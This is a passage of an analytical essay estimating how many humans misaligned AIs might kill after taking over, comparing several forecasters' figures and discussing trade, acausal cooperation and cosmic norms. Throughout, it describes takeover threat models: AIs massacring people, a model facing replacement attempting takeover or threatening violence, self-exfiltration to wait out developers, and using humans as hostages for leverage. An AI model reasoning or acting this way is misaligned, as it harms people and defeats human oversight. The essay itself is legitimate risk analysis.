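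Greenblatt replied that mass killing also provokes a response, while an AI that is slowly gaining control can keep going. In AI 2027, the final massacre adds almost nothing to the AIs' hold on power, and an earlier one would have been a needless risk. An AI might also want human allies for a while, and it isn't clear that killing 90 per cent of people would help it much more than killing 30 per cent.

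Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which typically kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Critics replied that coup leaders, unlike an AI, want a population to rule. He pointed out that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few citizens, but conceded that indiscriminate killing, which seldom helps coup leaders, might help an AI.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, notes that some forecasters think the best starting point is a reference class, a set of past events of the same kind, though he adds that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Coups seem a reasonable reference class for the early part of a takeover. A coup works when soldiers and officials go along with it, and plotters who start a massacre may lose their support. An AI that still needs people to run its power stations is in a similar position.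 Once robots can do that work, the comparison is much less reassuring.

Another reader expected more deaths because nuclear weapons already threaten everyone and harm people more than machines. An AI with enough working robots and factories to rebuild might try to start a nuclear war, especially if it feared that another AI would move first. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion deaths from the explosions, and he saw no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more. The reader accepted that their information about nuclear winter was probably out of date. Both numbers are far short of extinction, so whether humanity died out would still depend on what the AI wanted to do with the survivors.

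How much time an AI has also matters. The post *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025) points out that developers usually shut models down after a fairly short time. A model that expects to be replaced within a year has a reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail, and it may have to use or threaten violence. A model that has copied itself beyond its developers' control can instead wait until it is capable enough to win with less bloodshed.

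Failed takeover attempts can kill people too. Greenblatt argues that if many rogue AIs exist in different situations, mass death is more likely to suit at least one of them. For example, if ten AIs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of trying to kill billions, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would try. The AI that eventually takes over might care about humans a good deal, but it can't protect them from the AIs that failed. People could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if they couldn't prevent the final takeover, and a failed attempt might frighten them into being more careful.

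### Removing a species that could build a rival

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considered whether an AI could keep people from building a rival superintelligence by watching them instead of killing them. He thought taking them apart would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent it, particularly since they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

People replying to him suggested several less lethal precautions. The AI could seize every advanced chip, guard everyone, or destroy human technology. Eight billion people without industry are unlikely to produce a superintelligence, although most of them depend on that technology for food. One commenter thought an AI would have more to fear from its own successors, which would be far more capable than anything humans could build.

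The precautions would have to be very good. Suppose that sparing people left a one in a million chance of a rival that took half the universe. The AI's expected loss would be half a millionth of the universe, or 500 times what an AI that gave people a billionth of its care would accept. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could easily do better. He says it could reduce the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

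His answer is convincing for an AI that already controls the world's factories, but much less so for one that controls only part of the world and has few robots to spare. Greenblatt therefore counts these deaths as part of the takeover, so adding the rival-building danger to his figure separately would count some deaths twice.

### Wishes about humans

Training might also give an AI a harmful wish about people. Greenblatt puts the chance that such wishes lead an AI to kill many people at 8 per cent, and the chance that they lead it to kill everyone at 4 per cent. He keeps the figures low because he expects that an AI that reflected on its goals would end up wanting something less specific than a particular fate for the humans alive at the time. That seems reasonable, but the same reflection could remove a faint wish to keep those humans safe.

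The critic who compared humans to apples in a fruit budget asked why an AI would act on a small wish to preserve the Earth rather than one of many small wishes to improve it. It might want to make the planet more beautiful, fill it with intelligent life, or restore its ecosystems, and could kill everyone by doing so. Greenblatt answered that an AI can do what it likes with the Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else while giving up very little. This answer doesn't cover wishes about the people themselves. Christiano's list of possible motives includes wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and people could survive that in shelters. But the list also includes simply not liking humans, and an AI with that motive might not let people survive anywhere.

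Greenblatt also mentions that an AI could threaten to hurt humans to extract something from any outsiders who care about them and might pay for their safety, or that another agent could pay the AI to do so. He thinks the result would probably be worse than death.

Christiano considers his three main causes of death all more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all. He thinks war between AIs is the most likely, followed by killings during a takeover by weak AIs, and then AI preferences that conflict with human survival. If he is right, evidence that AIs care slightly about people would rule out only the least likely of the four causes.

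### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but they contain the most complete published calculation. All of these figures are conditional on misaligned AIs having taken over.

| Step | Greenblatt's figure |
|---|---|
| The AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, from care or payment | 85% |
| A small motive isn't enough | 20%, or 15% after allowing for large motives |
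| A motive exists and is enough | About 70% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people | 25% |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone (included in the line above) | 15% |
| Active wishes about humans kill everyone | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industry doesn't | 5% |
| Extinction from any cause | About 25% |
| Average share of living people who die | About 50% |

An 85 per cent chance that the motive exists, multiplied by an 80 per cent chance that it is enough, gives 68 per cent. Greenblatt also sees a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome impatience, races and neglect. He therefore cuts the chance that the motive isn't enough from 20 to 15 per cent, which raises the product to 72 per cent. Survival is slightly more likely still because the AI may not want rapid growth.

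That leaves a chance of up to 28 per cent that people have no adequate protection from industry, but he puts the chance that industry causes extinction at only 15 per cent. So he must expect some people to survive in nearly half of those cases. He puts the average share of people killed by industry at about 30 per cent: 15 percentage points from extinction, 7 from cases where a large fraction dies, and about 7 from cases where fewer do.

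The three extinction figures add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. Treating them as independent dangers that people must survive one after another gives

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%,

so the rounding makes little difference.

Greenblatt reaches his figure of 50 per cent for expected deaths by assuming that about 35 per cent of people die on average in the 75 per cent of cases without extinction. That adds about 26 points to the 25 from extinction. He doesn't show where the 35 per cent comes from, but combining his other figures gives roughly the same number. Outside the extinction cases, industry kills about 16 per cent of people on average and the takeover kills about 21 per cent. If hostile wishes kill another 3 per cent and the three causes are independent, together they kill about 36 per cent.

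In a later comment he said he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years, though complete extinction might take much longer. He started the notes to persuade someone that the dangers were greater than that person thought. The notes later became part of the argument about a book whose estimate of the dangers is much higher.

Greenblatt's 85 per cent covers both kindness and trade. He said it was maybe 60 per cent trade and 40 per cent the AI's own kindness, but that he didn't really know. A year earlier he had ranked kindness above trade. If kindness has the 50 per cent chance he gave it, and trade is independent of it, a total of 85 requires a 70 per cent chance that trade supplies a motive. That is far above the 35 per cent he once guessed for insurance schemes, although "trade" here also includes sales to aliens. A reader who accepts his view of kindness but expects nothing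 from trade would have to replace 85 per cent with 50.

### What the other numbers refer to

Other people's figures look as if they disagree more than they do, because they describe different events.

| Who | Event | Assuming | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | More than 99% of people killed | Takeover | 50%, later revised to about 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Every human dead within 300 years | Takeover | 25% |
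| Greenblatt, 2025 | Average share of living people who die | Takeover | 50% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions die | Takeover | 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Average share of people who die | Takeover | 89% |
| Levin, 2026 | Extinction, or a tiny remnant in captivity | Nothing | 29% |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | The AI has any motive to keep people alive | Takeover | At most 10 to 15% |
| MacAskill, 2026 | The human species continues after 2100 | Humans lose power | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more |

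Christiano's 50 per cent is compatible with Greenblatt's 25, since billions could die without humanity going extinct. Christiano has also put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans die because of one at 11 per cent, and dividing the second by the first again gives 50 per cent. He warned that his numbers change from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

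Soares has never offered a comparable number. In 2023 he said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he saw no plausible way for humanity to continue without first going through something he would call death. In 2025 he told Greenblatt that he was sceptical of putting more than 50 per cent on AIs selling copies of people to aliens, which seemed to him a narrow outcome, and that most versions of it would involve death anyway. He and Greenblatt define death differently, so they would still partly disagree even if they expected the same events.

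The commenter who gives at most 10 to 15 per cent, the same one who assigned points to stars and people, puts about 1 per cent on care from training, 1 per cent on payment from surviving humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent on aliens. Those aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. If 12 per cent replaced Greenblatt's 85 per cent, and 15 per cent of motives were still too weak, people would have adequate protection from industry in only about one takeover in ten. Greenblatt's conclusion depends far more on the 85 per cent than on his assumptions about violence.

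Levin's 89 per cent needs more care. His overall forecast gives 29 per cent to extinction or a captive remnant, 8 per cent to the death of between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to fewer deaths than that. If the middle group loses half its people on average, then

(29 + 8/2) / (29 + 8) ≈ 89%.

Levin seems to count every case with few deaths as one without a takeover. If another 13 points went to takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to 66 per cent. His figure and Greenblatt's may differ partly because only Greenblatt counts such takeovers.

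Levin does disagree with Greenblatt about the middle of the range. He expects a takeover to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He compares it to an airliner accident. Most such accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers. He also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise very sharply. He thinks people would probably fight desperately to stop an AI from boiling the oceans, which would give it a reason to exterminate them.

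Commenting on Hutchinson's (2026) *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, the forum user Linch took a similar view. Even in a very violent takeover, a death rate of around 35 per cent seemed implausible to Linch, who thought rates below 5 per cent and above 95 per cent were both more likely.

This doesn't contradict Greenblatt's average, because an even chance of losing 2 or 98 per cent of people also averages 50 per cent. But it does count against the cases where he expects many people to die and many to survive. The airliner comparison works well for an AI that is trying to kill everyone, since the defences would probably fail together, but less well for one that only wants to end resistance, because it can stop when the resistance does. And if the AI holds effectively all power before its industry heats the planet, a desperate fight needn't threaten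 it.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave his more hopeful figure in comments on Hutchinson's post. He argues that only a tiny fraction of AIs would need to care a tiny amount about keeping some humans. Their reasons could include nostalgia, scientific experiments, or promises made to win people over. But a few thousand people in a reserve would be enough for the species to continue, so an 80 per cent chance of the species surviving could still leave any particular person with a very poor chance. Levin would class that reserve with extinction. MacAskill's estimate also covers any loss of human power, including gradual losses that people feel fine about, which would be less deadly than a forcible takeover.

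Some figures aren't conditional on a takeover. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, the median answer was 15 per cent for mass loss of life if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, though only 12 people answered. The median for humans losing power without mass death was also 15 per cent. The poll's author gave 15 and 60 per cent respectively, which implies that at most a fifth of takeovers would be that deadly. Shlegeris puts the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Together these views imply that an average person has about a 17 per cent chance of dying this way. That figure isn't directly comparable with Levin's 89 per cent because they answer different questions.

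### Combining the parts

With its inputs written out in words, the formula for the chance that the AI spares its creators is

spared = [1 − (1 − care × right form × enough) × (1 − outside payment)] × (1 − killed anyway).

So the creators live if care or payment gives the AI an adequate motive and nothing else kills them.

The hopeful and bleak columns in the table are illustrations, not anyone's forecast. The middle column uses the earlier illustrative figures for care, its form, its strength and payment.

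| Input | Hopeful | Middle | Bleak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Right form | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Enough | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Outside payment | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Killed anyway | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Spared** | **54%** | **13%** | **4%** |

In the hopeful case, the AI's own care is enough 28 per cent of the time. Payment raises the chance of an adequate motive to 64 per cent, and deaths from other causes reduce the chance of survival to 54 per cent. In the bleak case, care is enough about one time in 800, so nearly all of the 4 per cent comes from payment.

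The right value for the last input depends on whose survival the formula is estimating. Greenblatt's figures for the takeover and for hostile wishes give about a 30 per cent chance that one or the other kills a particular person, so 0.3 is the value to use for one person's chance of survival. The same figures give only about a 9 per cent chance that everyone dies from one or the other. Using 0.09 brings the estimate closer to the chance that some people survive, and raises the hopeful result to 58 per cent.

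Replacing one value at a time in the hopeful or bleak set with the corresponding value from the other set shows which input has the most influence.

| Input swapped | Hopeful result falls from 54% to | Bleak result rises from 3.6% to |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 44% | 4.3% |
| Right form | 43% | 4.7% |
| Enough | 50% | 3.6% |
| Outside payment | 27% | 35% |
| Killed anyway | 45% | 4.4% |

Changing the probability of payment affects the answer far more than changing any other input. Care saves people only if three conditions all hold, so raising the probability of one adds little while another's is low. Payment can save people on its own. But this difference is partly due to how the formula divides the question, because payment also has several requirements, which the formula combines into a single number. An estimate of 0.5 for payment is worth checking against the result of multiplying the probabilities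 of those requirements together.

Without any payment, the estimated chance that slight care alone would save the AI's creators is 24 per cent in the hopeful case and less than 0.1 per cent in the bleak one.

### Where the formula breaks down

Multiplying the inputs gives the right result only if each one already takes account of the others. People's opinions on these questions tend to be related, because someone who expects AIs to resemble humans will be more hopeful both that AIs care and about the form that care takes. If a reader thinks the hopeful and bleak sets of inputs are equally likely to be right, their estimate of the chance of survival is the average of the two results, 29 per cent. If they average each input first and then use the formula, they get 25 per cent.

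Care and payment can also fail together, for example when an AI is in a desperate race. In the hopeful case, if payment works whenever care does and sometimes when care doesn't, the chance of an adequate motive falls from 64 per cent to 50, and the final answer falls from 54 per cent to about 43.

The strength of the AI's care also affects the last input, the chance that people die anyway. Suppose that in 100 takeovers the AI has a strong motive in 20 and a weak but adequate one in 44, and that people die anyway in 5 per cent of the strong-motive cases and 20 per cent of the weak-motive cases. They survive in about 54 of the 100 takeovers. If the strong motives rise to 40 and the weak ones fall to 24, they survive in about 57, although the chance of an adequate motive is still 64 per cent. The formula reflects this change only if the reader also lowers the chance that people die anyway.

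Every input must also be conditional on a takeover, which is itself evidence about the AI. The commenter who put the chance of care from training at 1 per cent argued that developers who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. If half of all powerful AIs cared about people, and 20 per cent of those took over compared with 60 per cent of the rest, only a quarter of the AIs that took over would care. This is a strong reason to doubt that such an AI would care a lot, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would care slightly, because a trillionth of care would hardly make an AI less likely to seize power.

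## What slight care does to the values that fill the universe

An AI that spares its creators out of slight care keeps nearly everything else. Slight care can therefore determine whether the creators survive while making almost no difference to whose values direct the rest of the universe.

As an illustration, take 100 civilisations with equal resources. Suppose that 90 of them lose control to misaligned AIs, that each of those AIs leaves its creators a billionth of what it has, and that nothing else kills anyone. The creators' values then direct

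0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ = 10.00000009 per cent

of all resources. Almost all of this comes from the ten civilisations that kept control. Yet all 100 species survive, whereas only ten would if the AIs were indifferent.

Two people who accept all these numbers could still disagree about what to work on. Preventing one of the 90 takeovers puts another 1 per cent of all resources under creators' values, about 11 million times as much as slight care in all 90 AIs would add. But it saves only one species, while slight care saves 90.

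The creators may receive even less than a billionth. If an AI delays its expansion to shelter them, the galaxies it loses drift out of everyone's reach. The creators might end up with one star out of the 2 × 10²¹ that the AI could have reached.

### How much a small share is worth

On a linear moral view, each extra flourishing world adds the same value, while on a saturating view, each adds less than the one before. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard a near-best future is to reach, considers both unbounded views and bounded ones, which limit how good the world can get.

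A simple saturating formula gives *x* galaxies a value of *x*/(*x* + *h*), where *h* is the number of galaxies at which value reaches half its maximum. The table uses this formula and assumes 20 billion reachable galaxies, so a billionth of them is 20.

| Moral view | Value kept with 20 galaxies | Value kept with one star |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One part in a billion | One part in 2 × 10²¹ |
| Half the value at 1 per cent of all galaxies | One part in ten million | One part in 2 × 10¹⁹ |
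| Half the value at one galaxy | 95% | One part in 100 billion |
| Half the value at one star | Nearly all | 50% |
| Only people now alive matter | Nearly all, if they live well | Nearly all, if they live well |

A saturating view is therefore reassuring only if it saturates early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that human values do saturate early. He says people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100. This is probably true of most people choosing for themselves, but someone with that preference could still think a hundred galaxies of happy strangers are a hundred times as good as one.

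The difference matters most in a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Suppose one option is a certain AI takeover that leaves the AI's creators 20 galaxies, and the other is a 10 per cent chance of keeping everything and a 90 per cent chance of death. On the linear view, the gamble is 100 million times better. Someone for whom one galaxy is worth half the maximum value would take the 20 galaxies, because those are worth 95 per cent of the maximum to them, while the gamble has an expected value of 10 per cent.

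In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares object even to a happy terrarium, because humanity could have "filled the stars with love and laughter and life". Their objection assumes only that 20 galaxies, or one star, would leave most of the possible value out of reach, which can be true even if value isn't strictly linear in resources.

Other things besides a small share could spoil life in a terrarium. *No Easy Eutopia* treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, so a low score on one can ruin a future that does well on the rest. If a terrarium scored 90 per cent on four equally important factors, such as health and comfort, but 10 per cent on its people's freedom to decide their own future, the product would be under 7 per cent. Someone with early-saturating values could therefore be content with the terrarium's size and still think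 its people had lost most of what matters.

### Whether the AIs' share has worth of its own

So far this section has given no value to the AIs' 90 per cent, which some people dispute. While arguing with Soares about kindness, Christiano described a position that he thought Soares had misunderstood. He associated it with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would prefer a universe shaped by human wants. But people shouldn't make huge sacrifices for this, or keep AIs as slaves forever to secure it, because they wouldn't want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. Another reason given is that people today benefit from their ancestors having let values change.

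On this account, the paperclip example misleads because paperclips are so dull. Christiano suggested reading "paperclip" as a stand-in for something alien and strange, drawn from the same diverse set of desires as human ones. He added that Sutton, when asked, agreed that human uploads would be better successors than powerful AIs, all else being equal. Christiano understood Sutton to be objecting to a slave society, which Sutton saw as the practical alternative.

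Soares thinks that many people who welcome AI successors accept that AIs won't care about vanilla ice cream, but wrongly assume that AIs will share a broad concern for all kinds of minds. He said that he would be much more in favour of speeding up AI if he believed that AIs would share this concern.

Christiano once guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, though he said more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. In the example with 100 civilisations, recovering 25 per cent would add 22.5 points to the creators' ten. That is 250 million times what slight care adds. For someone with linear values, it therefore matters far more whether an AI's main goals have any worth than whether it also cares slightly about its creators.

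His guess rests partly on the golden rule, since humans might hope for similar generosity from aliens in their position. He also warned against sympathising with AIs too readily. He thought comparing them to companies was just as accurate as the popular comparison to children, and an automated PepsiCo could spread through space maximising some goal descended from profit. Even an AI whose experiences matter morally might fill the universe with things that have no moral value. He preferred aligned AI because it would leave people free to think further before doing anything irreversible. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that a bad AI outcome was probably not literally as bad as a barren Earth, but still pretty bad.

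*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who see no value in futures shaped by unaligned AIs are often picturing a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser. That is a good reason not to assume the value is zero, but it doesn't show that the value is high.

The value could also be negative. One reader of Christiano's essay, most concerned about suffering, pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it helps guide behaviour. An AI that didn't mind suffering might therefore build vast numbers of worker minds that feel pain, if this made them work better. Here the form of slight care matters well beyond the creators' own planet, because the AI has a reason to find another design for its workers only if it cares a little about weak agents in general, not just about its makers.

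### What a small share can buy

Someone who owns a billionth of the universe could get more than a billionth of what they value by trading with other owners. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the likeliest route to a mostly great future is for some people to aim at what is good overall and strike deals with everyone else. They doubt that everyone will come to agree about what is good. People with different ethics now agree on things like health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. But with better technology, a life designed for the greatest pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. They compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

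Trade works best when each side wants different things from the same resources. Suppose an AI wants galaxies full of paperclips but could also run happy minds in a galaxy by giving up 1 per cent of its paperclips there, and its creators consider such a galaxy a tenth as good as one of their own. They could trade the AI one galaxy for happy minds in 100 of its galaxies, which are worth ten to them. Creators with a billionth of the universe could turn it into the equivalent of ten billionths, which is still almost nothing if value is linear in resources. Creators with a tenth could trade for happy minds in all the AI's galaxies and raise their total from 10 to about 18 per cent.

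Trade helps most when people who care about the good already hold a substantial share. Trade also requires the AI to respect what its creators own. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that threats could cancel or reverse the gains from trade, and creators in a terrarium would be easy to threaten.

Keeping control doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, given survival, was under 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. If that holds for each of the ten civilisations that keep control in the example, their tenth of all resources achieves 0.5 to 1 per cent of the best possible total. Some of the loss comes from disagreement about what to aim for. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, for instance, a "humanity forever" view requires great futures to remain recognisably human, while a "worthy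 successor" view requires them to be radically different. If people with these views still control the galaxies, they might divide them between themselves.

### Cooperation without contact

Civilisations too far apart ever to trade might still help one another. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think very much alike must each choose, without talking, between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Taking the money is better for each player whatever the others do, but each gets only $5 if they all take it, compared with $38 if they all give. Oesterheld argues that a player should give, because a player who reasons this way can expect the others, who think alike, to do the same.

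He then supposes that the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. One cares only about suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. It can reduce suffering slightly more, or do far more good for agents elsewhere who care about art and happiness, by those agents' standards. If it helps them, that is evidence that similar agents in worlds full of art will relieve the suffering there. Later writing, such as *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. It differs from a deal because nobody needs to predict what a particular partner will do or give it anything in return.

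To get the full benefit, Oesterheld argues, all the cooperating agents should act on the same compromise. If agent *i* has goals *u*ᵢ, they should all maximise

*u** = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where each λ is the weight on one agent's goals. An agent that favours its own goals passes up some exchanges that would leave everyone better off. But equal weights can be unfair in another way. If a millionaire and a beggar weighted their wishes equally, the millionaire would give half her fortune to the beggar's aims and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld would set the weights so that everyone gains by the same amount, probably adjusted for the resources each brings. He doesn't have a complete method for this, and much of his argument assumes that the agents' decisions are perfectly correlated.

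By that standard, creators left with a billionth of the resources would have very little weight of their own and would depend on whatever weight the AIs' care gave them.

### Three AIs that each care a little

Whether this care has more effect when several AIs share it depends on what they care about. Suppose three AIs each rule a distant region and reason exactly alike. One wants paperclips, one gold obelisks and one diamonds. Each AI gets one point for every galaxy that anyone uses for its own goal, and two points for every species that anyone spares, wherever that species lives. To spare its own creators, an AI must wait a year, which loses it three galaxies.

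Acting alone, each AI would lose three points and gain two by sparing its creators, so it kills them. But if all three AIs spare their creators, each loses three points and gains six from the three surviving species. This is Hofstadter's game again, with sparing creators in place of giving $2. An AI acting alone would have to value a species at more than three galaxies to spare it, but if the three act together, each only has to value a species at more than one.

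| AIs that care about every species | Combined gain from sparing one species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 points | All spare their creators, and each ends up 3 points ahead |
| Two | 4 points | All spare their creators if the two that care each use two galaxies for the third AI's goal, which leaves every AI 1 point ahead |
| One | 2 points | None spares its creators |

If each AI instead values only its own makers, sparing them gains it the same two points and loses it three, and the other two AIs gain nothing. All three AIs therefore kill their creators, even though they care about them. Special attachment may protect an AI's own creators better, because the AI doesn't have to divide its care among other animals, but cooperation at a distance adds nothing to that protection.

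General care doesn't get a larger share of the total weight in the compromise. If every AI gives it a billionth, it has a billionth of the combined weight however many AIs join. But the weight on each of their other goals shrinks as more goals enter. Let *f* be the share of AIs that care about every species, and let *g* be the share that hold any one main goal, with all main goals equally common. If a species is worth *k* galaxies to an AI that cares, and sparing it means giving up *c* galaxies, the compromise favours sparing it when

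*fk* > *gc*.

If half of all AIs care and there are a thousand equally common main goals, *k* needs to be only 0.006 galaxies when *c* is three. If all the AIs have the same main goal, slight care gains no advantage from being shared. Bostrom considers it possible that nearly all alignment failures produce AIs misaligned in the same direction, since nobody understands the mechanisms well.

The example also assumes that the AIs' choices match perfectly. Suppose instead that one AI sparing its creators raises the chance that each of the others does so by *r*. It then gains two points at home and expects 4*r* from elsewhere, so it spares them only if *r* is above a quarter. *What can we say about the cosmic host?* (2026) warns that very different minds may correlate only weakly, and that this kind of reasoning recommends cooperation only in proportion to how similar the minds are. For AIs that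 arose from different biologies and training methods, *r* could easily be below a quarter.

Creators who kept control may matter more to this compromise than merciful AIs do. In the example with 100 civilisations, these creators hold a tenth of all resources. If they spend a millionth of their share on saving other species, as Greenblatt once supposed evolved life might, they give that aim about 110 times as much weight as the 90 AIs that each devote a billionth of theirs. Slight care would then be a minor source of mercy wherever a fair number of civilisations keep control of their AIs and cooperate in this way.

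The approach remains unsettled. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (multiverse-wide superrationality, or MSR, is an earlier name for the idea) argues that differences between participants complicate such cooperation without making it unworkable, and that including more agents isn't always better. The centre hosted some of the original research but, according to its *Overview* of the subject, no longer treats it as a priority.

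### The cosmic host

Bostrom extends the idea of distant influence to a "cosmic host", the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists and may have norms, which its members could arrive at by developing in similar ways or by modelling one another's choices. He argues that people have moral and practical reasons to build AI that respects these norms.

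Slight care could affect how much say creators have in such norms, depending on how votes are allocated. Bostrom lists several possible systems, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per joule of free energy. In the example, voting by energy gives creators about 10 per cent of the votes. If surviving species and ruling AIs each count as civilisations, creators have 100 of the 190 votes, a narrow majority. If species in terrariums don't count, creators again have 10 per cent. Bostrom cautions that people shouldn't pick the system they like best and insist on it.

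He also suggests that the host may care less about a new AI's goals than about how cooperative it is, which could depend partly on how easily limited resources would satisfy it. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs with large, competing demands for resources, the host might prefer humans to solve alignment. But if most of the host's members are themselves misaligned AIs that share one goal, they might welcome another AI like them. Such a host wouldn't obviously support a norm against overthrowing one's creators, since its own members would have overthrown theirs.

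*What can we say about the cosmic host?* breaks the theory into five assumptions. Advanced minds must be rational in some useful sense, some must coordinate across vast distances, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 17 per cent. Many civilisations might also hide from one another or have no interest in distant regions.

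The same essay makes a more basic criticism, which is that a rule counts as domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it while losing almost nothing. Creators who have lost control can't punish an AI that breaks a promise to them, so a norm would protect them only if other powerful agents cared about their treatment or wanted the rule for reasons of their own. The essay does propose a few norms that rational agents might share, including one of giving some weight to every being that matters morally. That norm amounts to slight care, but the weight could be too small to save anyone.

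### Respecting boundaries

A norm against invading others' territory might attract wider support than a shared concern for the weak, because powerful AIs also have territory to protect. It would also require less of them, since three galaxies is a small loss for an AI that keeps all the others, whereas a norm of sharing the universe fairly with its creators could require it to give up half.

Carlsmith illustrates such restraint with a human who wakes up in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip makers who never suffer. He thinks it would probably be right to leave them mostly alone, even though other uses of their factories might be better. An AI that followed such norms would leave its creators' planet alone but could still do as it liked with empty galaxies. The creators would survive, but their values would not gain any more of the universe, except perhaps if the norms also settled who has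 a claim to empty space.

Carlsmith also thinks people should give some weight to what other agents want, but he rejects an ethics that simply adds up everyone's preferences, partly because the total would include sadists' preferences. That objection applies to Oesterheld's compromise too, because an agent that joins it may have to promote goals it finds repugnant in exchange for help with its own.

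Some agents might see no reason to respect boundaries. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith described "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for their own sake. An agent with such values might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and no deal would persuade it to slow down. How much it could take depends on whether defence in space is easier than attack. One commenter thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in most respects, and so expected uncontrolled locusts to destroy about 20 per cent of the value on average.

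### What to expect of distant agents

Evidence that slight care is common should change estimates of what happens to distant species more than estimates of what fills distant galaxies. It should lead us to expect that many more species are alive under AI rule, and that the AIs support protections for weak creatures when they have to give up very little. The change should be larger if the care extends to every species and the AIs' main goals vary widely, and much smaller if each AI is attached only to its own makers. Common care in AIs would also be a reason to expect more kindness from evolved aliens, since it would show that kindness can arise without the particular history that produced it in humans.

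If slight care is rare, nearly all the concern for weak creatures must come from civilisations that kept control, and the estimate should depend mainly on how many of those there are. In the example, if only 1 per cent of the AIs have slight care instead of all of them, the total weight on saving other species falls by less than 1 per cent, because the ten civilisations that kept control supply nearly all of it. But if all 100 civilisations lose control, the same change cuts the total to a hundredth of what it was, because there is no other source of concern.
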